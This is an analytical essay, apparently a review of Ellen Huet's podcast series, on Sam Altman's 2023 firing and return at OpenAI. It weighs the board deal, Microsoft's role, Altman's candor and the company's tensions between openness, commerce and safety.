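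Huet calls Sutskever's reversal, together with the letter, "the beginning of the end" of the attempt to fire Altman. With Altman and Brockman off the board, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote Sutskever by three to one, but they had lost the only director with standing among the staff, and any real chance that employees would accept the decision.

### Tuesday: the deal

The remaining directors then bargained over the terms of Altman's return. They wanted to keep him off the board until someone had investigated his conduct. Ghaffary says in the episode that Altman "holds all the cards" by this point and that he helped choose his new board.

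Altman's messages to Microsoft on Tuesday, November 21, show a harder negotiation. He reported a "positive update, ish" while Shear talked to the directors, and asked Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible board members. Scott's reply to one name was "strong strong no". Most of the names were blacked out when the exchange first came out, but a later version, which GeekWire reported during the trial, showed that Scott meant Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella admitted on the stand that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

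GeekWire describes this as close to a "shadow veto". Nadella's defense was that Altman had started the conversation and that OpenAI's board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Microsoft certainly had more influence than its lack of a board seat would suggest, but it didn't get everything it wanted, and Larry Summers joined the board despite Smith's objections. Altman had proposed a board of Summers, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that the plan was too risky, and warned Altman that his future "would be decided by Larry". Smith seems to have assumed that Taylor would support Altman and D'Angelo might not, which would leave Summers with the deciding vote. Altman wrote of the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether they could live with it.

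OpenAI announced the agreement late that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, though Sutskever kept his job. Taylor became chairman, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other two members. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman came back too, both without board seats. Meyer (2023) noted the next day, in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, that Altman had also accepted an investigation into his conduct. Brockman posted a picture of himself with a crowd of grinning employees and the words "we are so back".

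The episode therefore overstates Altman's victory by calling it a "complete win," and the claim sounds plausible partly because the episode leaves out D'Angelo. D'Angelo had discussed Altman's return with Murati on Sunday, and by Tuesday the deal included a seat for him on the new board. The messages don't show what he asked for in the talks or how much he shaped the settlement. But according to *The New Yorker*, Altman had insisted several times that everyone who supported his removal should resign. Musk's lawyer questioned him about that demand at the trial, California Insider reported. Altman returned under a three-member board that included D'Angelo, who had helped fire him.

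## How Huet weighs trust, safety and commerce

Altman returned under a new board that could, on paper, fire him as easily as the old one had. He had spent years telling audiences how important that power was. Huet judges him largely by what became of this promise, and says he "is slippery, especially when it comes to his words." She told Marketplace that Altman says things that sound uplifting and earnest, but "when the rubber hits the road, it's not always that simple."

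### "The board can fire me"

Huet's earliest example comes from a staff meeting in 2019. Altman brought Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a new OpenAI director, on stage and asked what he would do if Altman wasn't doing his job. Hoffman said he would help him. Altman asked what would happen if that didn't work, and Hoffman said he would fire him. No chief executive had ever asked Hoffman that in front of a whole company. Altman made the same point publicly at a Bloomberg conference in 2023, saying, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

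At Davos in January 2024, Brad Stone of Bloomberg reminded Altman of this. The audience laughed, but Altman didn't. He said the firing had confused him, but he had accepted that "this is the structure" and that the board had held all the power. He still thought it was important that somebody could fire him, but said "that entity has got to have some accountability too". To Huet, he sounded like someone who had asked others to hold him accountable and then shouted, "no, wait, I didn't mean it like that."

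This criticism is fair about the caveat, which Altman left out when he used the promise to win people's trust. It is less fair about the promise, because he said the board could fire him, and it did, but he never said he wouldn't try to come back. His later demand that everyone who had voted against him resign counts more heavily against him, because those directors had only used the power he had praised.

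His point about accountability is sensible, but it matters whom the board answers to. In November 2023 the directors ended up answering to employees, investors and Microsoft, none of whom had a vote. If the board could dismiss Altman only when those groups agreed, his reassurance to the public meant much less than it seemed to. He may have believed it at the time, so the example is better evidence of a weakness in OpenAI's governance than of dishonesty.

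Altman had given a more cautious answer in 2023, when an interviewer asked him why people should trust him: "You shouldn't." According to Marketplace, he added that if AI kept getting more powerful, people shouldn't trust one company with it, "and certainly not one person".

### Transparency

Altman also said in 2023 that people "deserve basically as much time asking questions as they want", and that it would be "super unreasonable" not to answer them. Huet contrasts this with several occasions when he avoided a question, and calls him "a scold". At Davos, Stone asked Anna Makanju, the OpenAI executive on the panel, what the five days had been like for her. Altman cut in to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera". When Emily Chang asked about his public feud with Elon Musk, he replied that most other people asked about the technology.

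Huet thinks Altman "changed his tune" after promising to be open, but the exchange with Chang shows that he was already avoiding questions in 2023, the year he made the promise. He could also reasonably say he meant questions about AI, not about Musk. The firing is a more legitimate subject because it concerns whether anyone can hold him to account, but Stone's question to Makanju was gentle. OpenAI's decision not to publish the WilmerHale investigation is a better example of a failure to be open than any of the clips.

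Huet also points out that Altman set conditions on financial help for his sister while recommending unconditional cash for everyone, but a person can support such a program and still handle a family dispute differently. The complaint Huet cites from the actress Scarlett Johansson is more relevant. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that OpenAI later released a voice so similar that it confused her family and close friends.

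### Public remarks and private ones

The board accused Altman of a lack of candor with its own members, which is a narrower charge than slipperiness. Dodging an interviewer's question is very different from telling a director that a colleague said something she didn't.

Altman's behavior in public is not strong evidence that he was dishonest with his board, because plenty of chief executives who are honest with theirs also oversell their plans and change the subject when a reporter brings up a feud. Huet and her team also had almost twenty years of recordings to choose from, and anyone who talks in public for that long will contradict himself at some point.

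Reports from people who dealt with Altman privately are better evidence. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee, tweeted during the crisis that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions, and had deceived and manipulated others. Irving had no board seat to defend, but he gave no details and didn't respond when Huet asked him to clarify.

In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes a more specific allegation from the published extract of Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025). The allegation is that Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. This closely matches what an unnamed source told Huet, and adds the names. It also leaves less room for an innocent explanation. Sutskever had supported Toner's departure at one point, but Altman can't have been thinking of Sutskever if he was telling him what McCauley had said. Altman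 may have misread something McCauley said. Mowshowitz considers this lie, if it was one, enough on its own to require Altman's dismissal.

Some people judged Altman much more harshly than Huet did. The podcaster Ed Zitron, who interviewed her in June 2024, before the last two episodes had reached the general public, praised her "excellent reporting" and called Altman a "manipulative con artist". When he described Altman as a "completely non-technical, semi non-technical guy" who had somehow risen to the top, Huet said this was perhaps not the fairest description. She called Altman "incredibly smart" and said his special skill was making deals and finding the right person to help him. She was also surprised that nobody had explained the firing more clearly, and wondered if there was no neat answer. That possibility fits Toner's later testimony about a pattern with no single cause better than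 a theory of one dramatic lie does.

### Commerce

Part 2 of the season shows OpenAI breaking promises long before the board fired Altman. In 2015 Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's technology would be "open source and usable by everyone". Open source normally means that anyone can inspect, change and share the code. OpenAI later held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it might be dangerous. Pieter Abbeel, a researcher who had already left OpenAI, described that decision as great marketing, caution, or both.

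In 2023 Altman asked an audience in Munich who would like OpenAI to release GPT-6 as open source the day it finished training. "Well we're not going to do that," he told them. He had come to define "open" as making technology available to everyone, but Huet points out that this definition would also cover Google Search.

Huet also found an internal email that Sutskever wrote a few months after OpenAI's founding. He said it would "make sense to start being less open" as the lab got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". She takes this to mean that OpenAI never intended to keep sharing its science and wanted an image of openness because it attracted researchers.

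One founder's email complicates Huet's case against Altman, though it can't establish what all the founders intended. Sutskever, who later accused Altman of lying, had been comfortable letting recruits believe in a kind of openness he expected to end. An OpenAI spokesperson told Huet that the company's mission had stayed the same but its tactics "have had to change".

The largest change of tactics came in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI, which its founders had conceived as an antidote to Google, now depended on a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards, called it "modern naivete" to think this would corrupt the mission. He argued that companies also serve customers, employ people and exist within societies. Huet calls his view "on brand for a billionaire venture capitalist", though she concedes the deal may have been the most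 practical way for OpenAI to pursue its mission.

Hoffman is right that a company can make money without betraying its purpose. But outside money could weaken the nonprofit board even if everyone meant well, as Microsoft and the employees with shares to sell showed in November 2023.

Money therefore explains Altman's return much better than his firing. None of the complaints Huet attributes to the directors is about profit. When Chang asked Altman about his lack of equity, he said, "I have enough money." Huet thinks he was being somewhat earnest, but that running the company also gave him power, fame and influence. She leaves some commercial disputes out of the final episode. Altman was seeking billions from Middle Eastern investment funds for a chip venture, and Sutskever and his allies reportedly objected that he was exploiting OpenAI's name.

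### Safety

Fear of AI had already split the company once. In 2021 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with six colleagues and founded Anthropic. He has said he "freaked out" when he first saw GPT-2 and wanted an organization with safety principles built in from "top to bottom". Huet takes this as a criticism of OpenAI and says the departures suggested that the group didn't trust Altman to do the right thing.

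She may be right, but Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* notes that Anthropic's founders had never clearly explained their reasons. Sutskever's later testimony that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research suggests they also disagreed about who should be in charge.

Huet then turns to the people who expect AI to wipe out humanity. Qiaochu Yuan, who once worked for AI safety organizations, told her he decided not to open a retirement account because by the time he could use it, either everyone would be dead or money would no longer matter. He also dropped out of a mathematics PhD after five years. He thinks part of the appeal of these ideas is a "very boyish desire to be a hero".

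Emily Bender, a computational linguist, told Huet that fears of AI destroying the world are sincere but misplaced. In her view, they distract from harm AI is already doing, such as labor exploitation, data theft and discrimination. They also advertise the technology by making it seem very powerful.

In 2015 Altman called advanced AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but after ChatGPT's success he usually said that AI would transform society, mostly for the better. Huet accepts that he is allowed to change his mind, but people complained to her privately that he tells listeners what they want to hear.

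Huet's own skepticism is clearest in part 2, where she calls OpenAI's models convincing mimics and says "we are still nowhere close to AGI." She said this in June 2024. By late 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Her skepticism may explain why safety plays such a small part in her account of the firing. She treats fear of AI mainly as a subculture with an interesting psychology. When she discusses Sutskever's motives in the final episode, she says only that he acted "maybe because of his beliefs about AI safety".

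There is a good case for giving safety a larger role. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, report that Sutskever told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection. The directors then considered merging with Anthropic and chose Shear, who feared superintelligent AI. The Daily Beast attributed the crisis to AI doomerism, and Moon (2024), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, wrote that the attempt to remove Altman was "over safety concerns".

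Shear, however, denied in November 2023 that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and said he wouldn't have taken the job without its support for commercializing OpenAI's models. He had only just arrived and presumably got his explanation from the directors, but it matches what Toner said after leaving the board. His denial doesn't rule out that the board had lost trust more generally in Altman's handling of safety.

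Mowshowitz goes further. He thinks Altman's allies spread a false story that the directors acted out of fear of AI or because of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. In his view, Altman tried to remove directors because he was suspicious of such people, and the directors fired him for ordinary misconduct. Mowshowitz worries that AI could kill everyone, so he has a reason to protect the cause of AI safety from blame for a failed firing. But he bases his argument on specific allegations, several of which are about safety.

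According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. Altman also allegedly told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review, but the head lawyer denied saying so. Mowshowitz objects to the false claim about what the lawyer had said, though he doesn't think skipping the review was crazy.

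A director could believe that a model was harmless and still want to dismiss Altman for giving a false account of how the company had checked it. The board needed reliable information to supervise safety, whether the concern was extinction or the present-day harms Bender describes, so to that extent a complaint about Altman's candor was also a complaint about safety.

### Blaming the board

Hoffman, who had left the board in early 2023, blamed the directors for the crisis. He said three of the four had no real experience on other boards. He also criticized them for leaving Brockman out of their discussions, presumably because he would disagree, and said competent directors want to hear disagreement. When Huet replied that a few of them had served on other boards, Hoffman clarified that he meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies.

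His narrower point has some force. Directors of such a company should know that employees may leave with a popular founder, and should prepare an explanation and a successor before they act. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, agrees that the board botched the firing. By his account of Hagey's reporting, the directors were counting on Murati, the source of much of their evidence, but didn't tell her why they had fired Altman when they asked her to replace him.

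Leaving out Brockman is easier to defend, because he would probably have warned Altman. The board's poor execution also doesn't affect whether its accusation was true. Huet can still reasonably complain that Altman welcomed accountability until somebody applied it, but that doesn't rebut Hoffman's criticism of the directors' competence.

Mowshowitz also thinks Altman won because his opponents "played badly", not because he maneuvered brilliantly. Altman once had five loyal directors on a board of nine, and he let three allies leave without replacing them.

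### Hagey and Hao

The two books published in 2025 emphasize different aspects of the firing. Hagey explains it mostly in terms of power and trust. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders and traced the crisis to power struggles. *The Optimist's Gambit*, TWiT's summary of an interview with Hagey, describes a year-long fight over who should sit on the board, and specific occasions when the directors felt that Altman had misled them.

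Karen Hao, a former *Wall Street Journal* correspondent, gives commerce more weight in *Empire of AI*. In Hetzner and Ivanova's summary, she traces the firing to Sutskever's and Murati's worries about Altman's alleged fixation on paying the bills at the expense of transparency. ChatGPT had started a rush for funding that Sutskever could no longer control. An article adapted from her book, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

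In *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, Hao told Democracy Now! that "quasi-religious movements" had developed in Silicon Valley around AI, a view close to Huet's in part 3. She isn't simply taking the side of the people who fear the technology.

The two books are compatible, and both give Murati a much larger role than Huet does. Their agreement isn't fully independent, since both authors relied on OpenAI insiders and probably spoke to some of the same people. In Hao's version, the pressure to sell products gave Altman a reason to hurry past safety checks, which in turn gave him something to hide from the board. Huet mostly keeps these subjects apart, covering commerce in part 2, safety in part 3 and the firing in part 5, and leaves her listeners to connect them.
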